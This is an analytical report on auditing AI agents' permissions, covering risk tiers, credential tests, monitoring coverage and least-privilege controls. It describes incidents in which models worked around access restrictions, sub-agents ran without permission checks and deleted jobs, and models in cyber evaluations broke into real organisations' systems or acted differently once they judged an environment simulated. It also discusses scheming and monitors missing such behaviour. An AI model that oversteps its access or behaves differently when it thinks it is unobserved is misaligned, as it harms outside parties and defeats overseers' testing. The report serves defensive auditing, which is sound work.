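Reversibility can also be a misleading guide to risk. Zheng and colleagues treat an agent's commits to a code repository as reversible, unlike commands that control an industrial chemical process, though they stress that reversibility depends on the application. If a build system runs the new code immediately and that code sends out a secret, undoing the commit will not recover the secret.

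ARC comes closer to measuring reachable harm because its dimensions include system reach, blast radius, reversibility and data sensitivity. A score of 3 on any dimension puts the agent in the high tier, so low scores elsewhere can't offset a serious danger. If ARC averaged the scores instead, an agent that scored 3 for irreversible actions and 1 on the other eleven dimensions would average about 1.2 and look safe.

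Liu and colleagues also use an average to separate the low and medium tiers, but it never changes the result, because an agent can be in the low tier only if all its scores are 1, which makes its average 1 too. The highest single score therefore sets the tier, apart from adjustments for autonomy.

In ARC, a system of several agents takes the highest tier of any agent in it, so Anthropic's incident agent would probably have moved to the high tier once it began working with the coding agent. The drawback of this caution is that agents reach the high tier easily. Long-term memory or access to a third party's system is enough to put an agent there. Slack and Google Docs are run by other companies, so a strict assessor could have put the incident agent in the high tier from the start. If nearly every useful agent is high-risk, the tiers no longer help a developer decide where to spend its review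 time.

### The cost of a few misplaced tasks

Putting a system in too low a tier can be much more expensive than putting it in too high a tier. A simple calculation shows why:

Expected loss = number of tasks × failure rate × loss per failure

Suppose agents fail on 1 in 10,000 tasks. In a given period they carry out 50,000 low-tier tasks, where a failure causes 1 unit of harm, and 100 high-tier tasks, where a failure causes 1,000 units. But 1% of the low-tier tasks run with access to high-tier assets.

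| Tasks | Number | Expected failures | Loss per failure | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low-tier | 50,000 | 5 | 1 | 5 |
| High-tier | 100 | 0.01 | 1,000 | 10 |
| Low-tier, but able to reach high-tier assets | 500 | 0.05 | 1,000 | 50 |

Without the misplaced tasks, the expected loss is 15 units, most of it from the high tier. The 500 misplaced tasks add 50, which brings the total to about 65. These tasks are about 1% of all the work but cause more than three-quarters of the expected loss. Even if only 0.2% of the low-tier tasks were misplaced, they would add as much expected loss as the whole high tier.

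To be 95% confident that fewer than 0.2% of low-tier tasks can reach a high-tier asset, an auditor would have to trace about 1,500 randomly chosen low-tier tasks and find none that can. Checking credentials is usually quicker because many tasks share them. If the low-tier tasks use 80 credentials in total, the auditor can trace all 80 and then count the tasks that use each one that can reach a high-tier asset.

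The calculation assumes that every failure in a misplaced task causes the full high-tier damage. Most failures probably would not, since an agent that makes a mistake may never touch the sensitive asset. If one failure in ten caused that damage, the misplaced tasks would add 5 units instead of 50, still equal to the expected loss from the rest of the low tier.

An average also doesn't show whether failures happen together. In the example, five of the 50,000 low-tier tasks fail per period on average. The average would be the same if all 50,000 failed together once every 10,000 periods, but the company would then lose 50,000 units at once. AI agents could fail together because many of them run on the same model and can read the same hostile message. A developer that rates each agent separately may therefore have no estimate of what they could do together. Combined risks become harder to "predict,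 observe, and contain" as agents gain authority, according to six-agency guidance led by the Australian Signals Directorate and quoted by ASIS International.

### Who assigns the tier, and when it changes

The team that wants an agent usually knows the most about it, but also has the most to gain from a low tier. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) considers a similar problem in deciding how widely developers should release their models. Developers can assign tiers quickly, but nobody verifies the result. Regulators have more authority but are slow and set coarse categories. The paper favours an independent body that certifies each tier against published evidence. Such a body could hardly rate every internal agent, but it could define the tiers and check a sample.

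*AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), a report from Apollo Research, proposes that a company's internal team evaluate each new AI system before staff can use it. A separate board, preferably made up of outside experts, would then decide whether to deploy the system, who could use it and for what purpose. Most of the proposal concerns people's access to powerful models, but the report notes that the same policies could also set an AI system's own access rights.

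| Scheme | What it sorts | Who decides | When the decision can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinton | Proposed uses of agents | Anthropic's security reviewers, with senior staff accepting the risk | As a small group tries the agent and staff watch the results |
| Liu and colleagues | Agents | Whoever completes the assessment | When capabilities, tools or context change |
| Zheng and colleagues | Uses of agents | The company, with help from trained risk advisers | When the company raises or lowers the permitted autonomy |
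| Stix and colleagues | AI systems and their users | A separate board | Before each new system goes into internal use |

To test a developer's ratings, the auditor can re-rate a sample of low-tier systems without seeing the reasons for the original ratings. Honest errors should make some ratings too high and others too low. If the developer's rating is the lower one in nearly every disagreement, teams are probably choosing the tier that saves them work.

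The auditor should also compare the date of each rating with the dates of later changes. Anthropic's incident agent would have failed this check because its assessment stayed the same after a new model arrived. ARC requires a new assessment when capabilities change, even if the permissions stay the same. Clinton similarly warns that a company can't govern fast-changing systems with a risk register it reviews only quarterly.

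There is less agreement about what the reassessment should conclude. Stix and colleagues argue that permissions should become narrower as models become more capable. Anthropic has instead widened its agents' access as failures have become less likely. But a lower failure rate may not be enough to justify wider access. If a new model failed half as often but each failure did three times as much damage, the expected loss would rise by 50%.

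The disagreement depends largely on which failures one expects. If most are accidental, a model that makes fewer mistakes can reasonably have more access. Stix and colleagues worry about scheming, in which a model covertly pursues goals that its developer does not share. Such a model might perform very well until it had an opportunity to do harm, so a good record would be weak evidence of safety. A sensible compromise would be to treat each new model the way Anthropic already treats new agents, introducing it to a small group and expanding access after watching how it behaves.

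Some developers also tie safeguards to how capable the model is. In an answer published in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Internal Deployments* (2025), OpenAI said models at its "Critical" capability level would need additional safeguards even if it never released them. It had no such models at the time, so the rule did not yet affect any agent's access. Google DeepMind's framework allows lower-risk actions to be reviewed afterward and may require real-time blocking for higher-risk ones, according to eWeek's *Google DeepMind Roadmap Sets Security Controls for AI Agents*.

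Government advice is more restrictive. Biometric Update's *Cybersecurity agencies issue new guidance for adopting agentic AI* reports that six agencies tell organisations not to give agents broad or unrestricted access to sensitive data or critical systems. Ideally, the guidance says, organisations should use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners also suggest considering other ways to handle repetitive work, including dropping tasks of little value. AI developers already use agents far more widely than this advice recommends. Even for low-risk tasks, the guidance treats the low risk as a reason to use an agent, not to give it broad access.

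### Whether compensating controls work

A developer may accept that a system could do serious harm but argue that a compensating control, such as human approval, justifies broad access. The auditor then has to find out how many dangerous actions the control stops.

In May 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Code users approved roughly 93% of permission prompts, and by August it put the figure at 97%. A perfect reviewer would also approve 97% of prompts if 97% were harmless, so a high approval rate does not prove that people are careless.

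Anthropic's study provides better evidence. The company hired 1,053 professional testers to work on coding tasks, and partway through each session the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it, while the auto mode classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89.0%). The testers caught only 6 commands that the classifier missed, so using both checks would have blocked 89.6%.

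The testers were not working on their own projects, so they may have been less careful than engineers protecting a service they run. Even so, a developer that relies on similar prompts should have to show that its own staff do better. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, warns in *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026) that approvals people click through may create only "the illusion of oversight". It suggests task-scoped permissions for higher-risk uses but acknowledges that these are inconvenient for recurring jobs, such as updating a calendar every day.

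The figures for permission prompts may not apply to other kinds of review. Claude Code users reject 39% of proposed plans but only 3% of individual permission requests. People may reject a plan because they want something else, but they seem to pay more attention to a whole proposal than to a single command. The engineer who reviewed the incident agent's fix may therefore have been a much better safeguard than a permission prompt. To judge that kind of review, an auditor needs to know how often reviewers reject or correct agents' code, and how many harmful changes they miss.

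Automated review can also miss actions that users did not authorise. In an earlier test, Anthropic gave its classifier 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted, and the classifier let 17% through. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated the action as having the user's consent. For example, an instruction to tidy up a proposed code change does not authorise the agent to overwrite the repository's history. Anthropic says auto mode should not replace careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure.

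Anthropic also found some evidence in real use. Among sessions its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode involved serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested. Users were not randomly assigned to a mode, so differences in their work could explain some of the gap.

OpenAI's reviewing agent denied the action in 90.3% of synthetic cases in which Codex overreached. Trębacz and colleagues caution that the reviewer cannot guarantee security or protect against a scheming model. It reviews only requests to act outside the sandbox. If Codex can do serious damage inside the sandbox, the reviewer never sees the dangerous action, so its success rate doesn't justify giving Codex broad access there.

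The same problem affects any control that applies only to the high tier. Suppose the developer in the worked example required approval for every high-tier action. If the check blocked 13.6% of failures, as the human testers did, the expected loss from that tier would fall from 10 units to about 8.6. If it blocked 89%, as the classifier did, the loss would fall to 1.1. Either way, the 500 tasks misplaced in the low tier would still add 50 units, because they wouldn't need approval.

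## Testing whether the limits hold in use

A permission setting records what a system is meant to be able to do. The limit works only if the server that receives a request looks up the right setting, reads it correctly and refuses any request the setting doesn't allow. Any of these steps can fail even when the settings page looks correct.

Sometimes the limit takes effect too late. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, people reported three flaws in Claude Code that could let a project's code run before the user had agreed to trust the project. A design review would have found the prompt asking for that agreement, but the code could already have run by the time the user answered it. Anthropic fixed the flaws by waiting for the user's answer before processing the project's settings. A limit can also work as configured and still be too weak, like the network filter that let files leave Claude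 Cowork through an approved domain.

The auditor therefore has to test the limits directly, and five tests cover most of them. Each test uses the system's own credential in the environment where the system normally runs. The target must be harmless, such as a file the company doesn't need when testing a ban on deletion, because the action will go through if the limit has failed.

### Requesting an action outside the scope

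Suppose the test-fixing agent's token should cover only one repository. The auditor first uses the token to write a file to that repository, then tries to write one to a disposable second repository created for the test. The second write should fail, but if both fail, the cause may just be a broken connection.

The expected response is error 403. Some services return error 404, "not found", to avoid revealing that a private resource exists. The auditor then needs a second account to confirm that the repository is there. A request that times out doesn't show whether the limit holds.

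A script should send the request, not the agent. If the auditor asks the agent to write to the second repository and it declines, the test doesn't show whether the server would have blocked the write. The agent's restraint is also less dependable than a block on the server. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which Claude worked around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee. The company found little real-world impact, but an agent that behaved well in one test might still work around a restriction in another.

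The auditor repeats the test for each kind of boundary, such as a protected branch, another user's job, or an outside network address. The auditor should first test the actions with the highest severity weights.

### Expired and revoked credentials

To test expiry, the auditor issues a token that lasts ten minutes, confirms that it works, and tries it again after it has expired. The server should return error 401. Many servers allow a few minutes' leeway because computers' clocks differ, so the token may still work thirty seconds after it expires, but it should not work an hour after. Each server that accepts the token needs its own test, because each one checks the expiry time itself.

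A connection opened before a token expires may stay open afterwards, which matters for agents that work for hours. The auditor should test both a new connection and an existing one after the token expires. If the agent also has a refresh token, the auditor should try using it to renew access after the task has ended.

Auditors need to measure how long a credential keeps working after it is revoked. The auditor's script uses the credential to send a harmless read request every five seconds, an administrator revokes the credential, and the script continues until the server refuses a request. The delay is the time between the revocation and the first refusal, accurate to about five seconds.

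Some servers check the token with the authorisation server at every request, so revocation works almost at once. Others cache the last result for a while. Others check only the token's signature and expiry date, so they keep accepting a revoked token until it expires. A one-hour token revoked after ten minutes could then work for another 50 minutes, during which an agent making two requests a second could make 6,000 more.

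The developer should also rehearse the whole process and time it from when somebody reports a leaked key. Finding the key's owner and an administrator authorized to revoke it may take much longer than revoking it.

### Log entries against permissions on record

The first three tests use requests that the auditor makes up, but the fourth uses real ones. The auditor draws a random sample of successful requests from the servers' logs and notes the identity, action, resource and time of each. The auditor then looks up the permissions each identity had at the time of its request, rather than its current permissions.

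If a request succeeded without a permission on record, either the server is not enforcing the limit or somebody granted the permission without recording it, and the auditor should report either as a finding. The auditor should also check that the log contains the refused requests from the first test. If they are missing, the log is incomplete, and the absence of other refusals is weak evidence that none occurred.

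A recent failure at Anthropic shows why it helps to plant an event that should appear in a log. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that contractor traffic went without biological safeguards for eleven months. A security blog's commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), explains that the setting that disabled the filters also disabled the logging of their alerts. Nobody could tell whether alerts were missing or there had been no dangerous requests. Anthropic later reviewed the transcripts it had kept and found no evidence of concerning misuse. A planted request that the filter should have flagged could have revealed the problem on the first day.

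The sample should come from complete server logs, not just the traffic that the developer's monitoring read. The same commentary reports that one of Anthropic's monitors reads 25% of consequential tool calls from common coding agents, but only 0.2% of most other internal traffic that uses tools.

### Sub-agents and their parents

The fifth test checks that a sub-agent can perform an action on a resource only if its parent can too. The auditor collects requests that the servers refused when the parent sent them, has the parent start a sub-agent, and sends the same requests from the sub-agent's environment. If sub-agents can start others, the auditor repeats the test one level down.

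A sub-agent with the same credentials as its parent but no approval step can do more in practice, because nothing interrupts it. The auditor should therefore check that the sub-agent also has its parent's sandbox, approval rules and logging. Revoking the parent's credential should cut off the sub-agent too, and the auditor can time this the same way as before.

### The jobs that a sub-agent deleted

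Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026, section 5.2.5) describes an incident at the company involving this kind of sub-agent. An employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. Because of outdated instructions, the agent started sub-agents with their permission checks switched off. Anthropic's monitoring covered neither the employee's use of AI nor the sub-agents.

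The company found out when one of the sub-agents deleted a large number of jobs. Anthropic believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but has no monitoring record to confirm this.

The sub-agent test would have revealed the missing permission checks. Comparing credentials alone might have revealed nothing, since the sub-agents may have had the same ones as their parent. The out-of-scope test would have exposed a second gap, because an auditor who created a disposable job under another account could probably have deleted it. Comparing the cluster's logs with the monitoring records would have shown that some activity was unmonitored.

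Anthropic now has controls that it thinks would very likely have stopped the sub-agents from running without checks. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published at the end of August, adds that the company was building controls to keep employees from accidentally running agents with weaker safeguards. These measures deal with how the sub-agents started, but they don't necessarily stop an agent with working permission checks from deleting the wrong jobs. Preventing that would take a limit on the cluster itself.

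The records have improved less clearly. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) quotes the company's admission that its offline monitoring still does not cover all employees or all use of its most sensitive clusters. In a later post, Anthropic reports that it has extended this monitoring to most other internal use of its most capable models as agents. Because some use remains unmonitored, there could be another incident that nobody can explain.

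### The contractors' key

In April 2026, contractors at companies that label data for Anthropic exploited a flaw in a data collection platform and obtained an API key. The key gave them access to several models, including Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had not released to the public. They could use that model for roughly two weeks. Bloomberg described what may be the same episode that month in *Anthropic's Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026), reporting that members of a private online forum had been using Mythos since the day Anthropic announced it.

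An auditor could have used the platform's key to request each of Anthropic's unreleased models. If the contractors' work did not require Mythos Preview, the server should have refused the request for it. If the work did require it, this test would have passed, and the auditor would have had to find the problem by comparing the key's logged requests with the labelling tasks it was for.

Anthropic contained the access within 90 minutes of learning about it and closed the route the same day. The contractors had no access to model weights or customer data. Ninety minutes is a good response time, but it was less than half a percent of the two weeks the contractors had access, so faster revocation would have barely shortened that period. A daily comparison of the key's use with its purpose might have cut it to a day or two.

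### Test machines with an open connection

Anthropic regularly tests how well its models can break into computers by giving them a fictional scenario in which they have to retrieve secret information from another machine. In July 2026, the company reviewed 141,006 runs of such tests. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that in six runs, Claude reached the internet and gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations. In the most serious case, it obtained credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of production data.

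Claude was told in its instructions that it had no internet access, and Anthropic believed this. But a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the outside company that supplied the test environments, had left the connection open. The earliest of the three incidents happened in April, and the two affected organisations that Anthropic managed to contact had not noticed anything.

The out-of-scope test would have exposed this gap in seconds, because the auditor would have tried to reach an outside address from inside each test environment. Anthropic acknowledges that checking every route to the internet before the tests began would have helped it find the problem sooner. Reviewing the instructions or Anthropic's own network settings would not have found it, because the fault was in another company's environment.

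The company paused the tests and made several changes:

- Test environments should have no internet access by default, and whoever runs a test should verify this before every evaluation.
- The only permitted outside connection is to the model's own API, and the API keys stay outside the environment.
- A classifier now blocks attempts to leave the test environment before they run, ends the task and alerts a person.
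- Prompts should state the limits as instructions ("you should not access the internet") and not as facts about the environment.

The first change is the most valuable, because it turns the auditor's test into a routine check. Anthropic admits that it had relied largely on the configuration of the environment for defence, and the classifier adds another layer. In trials on the incidents, Anthropic found that its live blocking monitors reliably caught the behaviour. But other monitors, which read the model's reasoning afterwards, would have missed one incident because they classified the environment as simulated based on that reasoning.

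Meta had an incident similar to Anthropic's. According to Charnock and colleagues, a misconfigured sandbox let one of Meta's internal models reach the internet during cybersecurity testing, and the model compromised another company's systems.

A test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates AI models, failed differently. AISI had deliberately given Claude Mythos 5 internet access, so a connection test would have found nothing wrong. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs the model took actions that affected real people and organisations and went beyond the intended scope, which the network did not enforce. At that rate, ten closely supervised trial runs would have had about a 90% chance of revealing the problem. AISI no longer provides internet access as standard in its cyber tests.

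### How many checks are enough

Nobody can test every credential against every forbidden action, so the auditor tests a random sample. Suppose that a fraction p of all these combinations would wrongly succeed. The chance that n independent random checks all come back clean is

(1 − p)ⁿ

The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%. If the true rate were any higher, the sample would have contained at least one failure more than 95% of the time. Solving for p gives

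p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. With 300 clean checks, the auditor can report a failure rate below 1%. With 59, the exact formula gives a bound of 4.95%, so the auditor can report a rate below 5%. The bound is an upper limit, not an estimate, and the failure rate could well be zero.

One failure in 300 checks raises the 95% upper bound on the failure rate to about 1.6%, and two raise it to 2.1%. To report "below 1%" despite one failure, the auditor would have needed about 475 checks. The auditor has to choose the number of checks beforehand, because adding more until the result looks good invalidates the 95% confidence level. If the developer fixes the fault, the auditor draws a new sample instead of deleting the failure from the old one. If the developer claimed that no agent could ever do something, a single failure refutes the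 claim.

A failure rate "below 1%" can also be a very weak assurance, since it would allow up to 1,410 failures in 141,006 runs. Only about 1 run in 23,500 harmed an outside organisation in Anthropic's July review, so an auditor who read 300 random transcripts would have had a 1.3% chance of seeing even one such run. The auditor could have truthfully reported a rate below 1% while missing all three incidents. Testing the connection would have worked far better because it was open whether or not Claude used it. Wherever possible, an auditor should sample attempts to cross a limit instead of searching records for the resulting harm.

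Checking a sample also can't reveal problems in records missing from the list it was drawn from. Anthropic's first review missed a set of transcripts that also had internet access. The company found them in August while assembling material for METR, and they contained a fourth incident, from January. It then searched about 481 million transcripts, of which an automated scan picked out 9.2 million for closer review, and found no other incidents as serious.

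### When failures cluster

The 3/n rule assumes that each check provides new information. If the auditor sends the same forbidden request to the same server 300 times, the server applies the same access rule each time, and the auditor learns little more than from a single check.

Real failures often share a cause. The four incidents at Anthropic involved seven runs, all in environments built by the same partner, and four of the seven were repeats of one evaluation. Statisticians allow for this by calculating an effective number of checks:

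Effective checks = n / (1 + (m − 1)r)

Here m is the number of checks in each environment, and r measures how similar the results within an environment are, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). Suppose the auditor makes 300 clean checks, 30 in each of ten environments.

| Similarity within an environment (r) | Effective checks | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 | 1.0% |
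| 0.1 | 77 | 3.8% |
| 0.5 | 19 | 14% |
| 1 | 10 | 26% |

The auditor cannot estimate r from a clean sample, because every result is the same. The auditor has to estimate it from knowledge of how the developer builds its systems. If all the machines in an environment use the same network configuration, r for a network test is close to 1.

Spreading the same 300 checks across 150 environments, two in each, lowers the bound to about 2%, even when r is 1. The auditor should also test every environment that a different team or an outside company built, however few agents run there, since a random sample could easily miss it.

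A low overall miss rate can hide an area that is not monitored at all. OpenAI reports that its monitoring misses less than 0.1% of internal traffic, but its models broke into Hugging Face during cybersecurity evaluations that its reasoning monitors did not cover. One planted alert in each type of evaluation would have exposed this gap. OpenAI has since extended its monitoring to tool-using evaluations of sufficiently capable models.

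### When a system behaves differently under test

The arithmetic also assumes that the tests resemble ordinary use. A test copy of a service may have stricter settings than the live one, and staff who know the date of a test can tidy up permissions the day before. The auditor should test live systems where this is safe. Charnock and colleagues list unannounced assessments as one option. If the audit is announced, the auditor can still keep the choice of credentials secret until the day.

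Agents are harder to test than servers because they may respond to signs that a situation is artificial. After the incidents, Anthropic simulated similar situations. In one simulation, Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, showed such behaviour about 30% of the time. When Anthropic recreated the Mythos 5 incident, the newer models took harmful actions only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated. They might be more careful on the real internet, or they might wrongly conclude that it was simulated too, as Mythos 5 appeared to do. Anthropic is cautious about what the results predict, and its testing before release had not shown that Mythos 5 could behave this badly.

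A single good outcome is also weak evidence about an agent because an agent can act differently each time it faces the same situation. Repeating a test is therefore useful for an agent, though it adds little for a server with fixed rules. In one of the original incidents, an internal research model stopped its attack when it identified its target as real. Anthropic first described this as the behaviour it most wanted to see. When it later reran the model from points in the same transcript, the model continued the attack in most of the reruns.

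Where a limit depends on an agent's restraint, the auditor needs many runs in varied situations. The results apply only to the model tested, because models can differ greatly. When AISI ran its challenge 122 times with several models, Mythos 5 accounted for nine of the ten runs that led to unsanctioned actions on the live internet. A developer that replaces the model behind an agent has to repeat the tests.

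## Narrowing access and keeping it narrow

Narrowing access can cause harm if it takes away something an agent needs. A recommendation to narrow access therefore needs evidence, just as a finding of excess access does.

### Removing permissions and splitting accounts

The simplest remedy is to remove permissions the agent doesn't need, starting with those that could do the most harm. The developer saves the current settings, removes one group of permissions, such as the right to delete repositories, and watches for refused requests. If a refused request turns out to be legitimate, the developer restores only that permission.

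Removing a single permission can sometimes reduce risk substantially. The Frontier Model Forum's June 2026 brief suggests ways to break up the dangerous combination of private data, untrusted content and outside communication. For example, an email agent could be limited to reading mail from trusted senders or to writing to approved recipients. The auditor can recommend whichever restriction interferes least with the agent's work.

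In guidance published in July 2026, Microsoft recommends building roles around small tasks, such as "create a draft ticket", instead of around teams. An agent that finds and repairs faults would have one role for investigating and another for making changes. Deletions, exports and changes to permissions would need extra approval.

Agents that share an account need separate ones before the developer can narrow their access individually. Splitting the account takes five steps:

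1. Create an account for each agent, with a named owner and a written purpose.
2. Give each account only the permissions its agent needs.
3. Move the agents over one at a time.
4. Watch the old account for any remaining use.
5. Revoke the old account's credentials.

A developer that skips the last step ends up with more standing access than it had before. Microsoft advises developers to keep each agent's identity stable after that step and put time limits on its permissions instead.

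### Credentials for a single task

Even a narrow role gives an agent standing access. With task-scoped credentials, the system that starts the agent requests the permissions the task requires from an issuing service. The service checks the request against the agent's maximum allowed permissions and issues a short-lived credential, which it revokes when the task ends.

Existing tools can do much of this. Parkinson and colleagues note that a GitHub app can already obtain tokens that cover only named repositories and permissions and expire after an hour. So that the token doesn't outlast a ten-minute job, the developer also has to revoke it early or control its use through a proxy. The Frontier Model Forum still lists this approach, which it calls "adaptive least privilege", among its open research questions.

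The difficulty in narrowing access is working out which permissions a task needs before it starts. An engineer can list them once for a nightly build, but when a request is open-ended, software has to predict them from the description.

### How well software predicts what a task needs

Noyan's September 2026 evaluation used 600 invented tasks from six departments. Each task's label listed the minimum permissions it needed, from a set of 15. Noyan trained RoBERTa-large, a small language model, on 500 of the tasks and tested it on the other 100. Noyan also tested Claude Haiku 4.5, a larger general-purpose model, on those 100 tasks after giving it six examples. For both models, the confidence threshold for granting a permission was higher for dangerous permissions than for harmless ones.

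| Result on the 100 test tasks | RoBERTa-large | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks missing at least one needed permission | 21% | 11% |
| Tasks with at least one unneeded permission | 23% | 42% |
| Average severity weight of unneeded permissions | 0.63 | 1.12 |

The 15 permissions have a total weight of 31, so both models left little unneeded access. But a tool that wrongly withholds access from one task in five would frustrate most engineers. With only 100 test tasks, the true rate for RoBERTa-large could plausibly be anywhere from 14% to 30%.

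Noyan had set two conditions in advance for using such a system to block access. Fewer than 10% of tasks could lack a needed permission, and precision (the share of granted permissions that tasks needed) had to average at least 0.90 across the permission types. None of the six settings Noyan tried for each model met both conditions.

The classifier's two kinds of error had different causes. At Noyan's recommended setting, permissions to read databases, email and the company wiki accounted for 58% of the unneeded grants. Permission to read "the database" covers both harmless and sensitive tables, so no classifier can grant access to one without the other. Noyan argues that splitting such permissions would now help more than improving the classifier. The wrongly withheld permissions were spread across twelve types and had no single fix.

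Noyan also tested fixed rules against dangerous combinations of permissions, such as reading a database and making web requests. The rules added nothing when the classifier was working. Without it, they removed 11.5% to 13.6% of the weighted access in three departments but blocked 6% to 31% of those departments' legitimate tasks. Of the 57 blocked tasks, 56 did not use both permissions in the forbidden pair. A rule that acted only when an agent tried to use the second permission should avoid most of these errors, but Noyan did not test one.

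All the tasks were synthetic and legitimate. An attacker who could alter a task's description might get the classifier to grant more access, but the experiment did not measure how often that would work. A description can also be accurate but incomplete, because an agent may discover halfway through a repair that the fault is in another repository. A developer could start by logging the classifier's decisions without enforcing them, then compare them with the access the agents actually needed.

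### Access that expands and contracts

The October 2026 proposal for elastic least privilege, by Parkinson and colleagues, lets an agent request more access as it works. The agent starts with a small baseline, and its owner sets the most it can ever obtain. Anything above the baseline comes as a lease, lasting up to 60 minutes for reading and 20 for writing in the paper's example. The leases draw on a budget that refills over time:

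Cost per minute = risk multiplier × sum of (permission weight × repetition factor)

The sum covers every permission above the baseline. The risk multiplier grows as the agent approaches a forbidden combination of permissions, and the repetition factor grows when it makes many requests in a short time. Before choosing, the agent sees how much of its budget each option would use, and it can return a permission early to save budget. When a lease expires or the budget runs out, the issuing service withdraws the extra access, whatever the agent does.

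In the example, the budget holds 600 units and gains 5 a minute, so an agent can use at most 600 + 60 × 5 = 900 units in an hour unless its owner adds more. A write permission uses at least 3 units a minute, so the agent could hold no more than five for the whole hour.

Parkinson and colleagues illustrate the scheme with a short simulation and have not tested it on real agents. In the build repair described earlier, waiting to request write access uses 93 units instead of 240. In another simulated task, a malicious message tells the agent to collect private code and publish it. The agent gets read access to eight private repositories before the budget runs short, and a ban on combining that access with publishing stops it from publishing anything. The owner receives one request covering 22 more repositories instead of 22 separate prompts.

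The researchers chose the numbers to show how the scheme behaves, so there are no error rates to compare with Noyan's. It is also unknown whether real agents would respond to the prices. The researchers suggest comparing four groups of agents: those that see no prices, those told to prefer low privileges, those that see prices, and those that see prices and have an enforced budget.

The scheme works only if every route to a resource goes through the issuing service. A key stored inside a tool would bypass that service. An attacker could also block legitimate work by making an agent waste its budget. For now, an auditor could recommend a trial of the scheme but shouldn't count it as a proven control.

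Training may also reduce overreach. Tu and Tu (2026), in *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents*, trained a small model on 1,500 tasks to use no more authority than each required. On 500 new tasks, excess-authority errors fell from 4.56% to 0.79%. They recommend using this training alongside permission gates and sandboxes, which it does not replace.

### Keeping the credential away from the agent

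An attacker can still steal a short-lived credential before it expires. A proxy outside the agent's environment, like the one Claude Cowork uses, can prevent this. Docker's *Credentials* page describes one for its sandboxes. The agent's environment contains a placeholder such as "proxy-managed" where the key would normally be. If the destination of a request matches a known service, the proxy adds the real key before forwarding the request.

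*Caging the Agents* (2026) describes a similar proxy for agents in healthcare, where an audit had found credentials scattered across startup scripts and configuration files. The proxy also limits the frequency, destination and size of the agents' requests.

In *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary*, Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues (2026) ran 16 security checks on their own company's version, which passed them all. Code in the sandbox could make an authenticated request to GitHub but could not find the credential. The credential was also absent from requests to three websites that send back whatever they receive. However, the tests were few and did not cover redirects between sites.

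A proxy hides a token but doesn't reduce its permissions. Kenney and colleagues estimate, on their own 25-point scale, that the proxy reduces the risk from pasting a secret into a prompt from 25 to 4, but the risk from an over-privileged connection only from 20 to 15. An auditor who recommends a proxy should usually also recommend a token with narrower permissions.

### Checking each action

OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) points out that a valid credential may give an agent access to a system without establishing which actions it is authorised to take there. Runtime policy rules can determine this by checking each action, its target and its details before it runs. A developer might let an agent restart a test service, block it from deleting a production database, and refer any restart of a production service to the engineer on call.

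The Frontier Model Forum recommends fixed controls outside the agent's reasoning, where text that the agent reads cannot override them. Some decisions also need judgement, because the same command can be right for one request and wrong for another. Anthropic's auto mode uses a two-stage classifier for these decisions. The first stage is quick and errs towards blocking. On 10,000 tool calls by Anthropic's staff, it wrongly flagged 8.5% of the harmless ones. A slower second stage reconsiders the flagged calls, which reduced false blocks to 0.4%. However, the second stage also clears some real overreaching actions, which raised the share missed from 6.6% with the first stage alone to the 17% mentioned earlier.

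When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer method. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, auto mode asks a person to step in. If nobody is available, it ends the process. One false block therefore doesn't ruin a long task, and an agent can't keep trying variations indefinitely.

### What narrower access costs

*Permission Denied* (Davidovich, Amar and colleagues, 2026) provides the best measurement of how much restrictions hinder agents' work. It tested 12 coding agents on 89 tasks, three times each, under three sets of restrictions. The loosest gave agents full administrator rights and open internet access. The middle one removed the administrator rights. The strictest also limited agents to a list of approved web domains and made most of the file system read-only.

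Under the strictest policy, every agent's success rate fell, by 7.1 to 18.3 percentage points, and its running costs rose by 16% to 167%. Seven tasks became impossible because the policy forbade something they required. On the other 82, average success fell from 72.5% to 65.1%. Removing administrator rights accounted for most of that drop, since it alone lowered the average to 66.9%.

The agents rarely gave up when something blocked them. Most of the additional failures were timeouts or wrong solutions. In two tasks examined more closely, almost all the extra cost came from workarounds, such as building a set of tools from source because the agent could not install it normally. A developer that narrows access should therefore expect higher bills even for tasks that still succeed.

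The losses were also predictable. When the researchers replayed the benchmark's own solutions under the strictest policy, 50 still worked. Agents' success rate hardly changed on those tasks, but it fell from 70.3% to 54.5% on the 32 tasks that needed a different solution. An auditor can similarly replay the commands from past tasks under the proposed limits before any agent runs. The experiment did not measure how much the restrictions improved safety, and it restricted the agents' computers, not tokens for a company's services.

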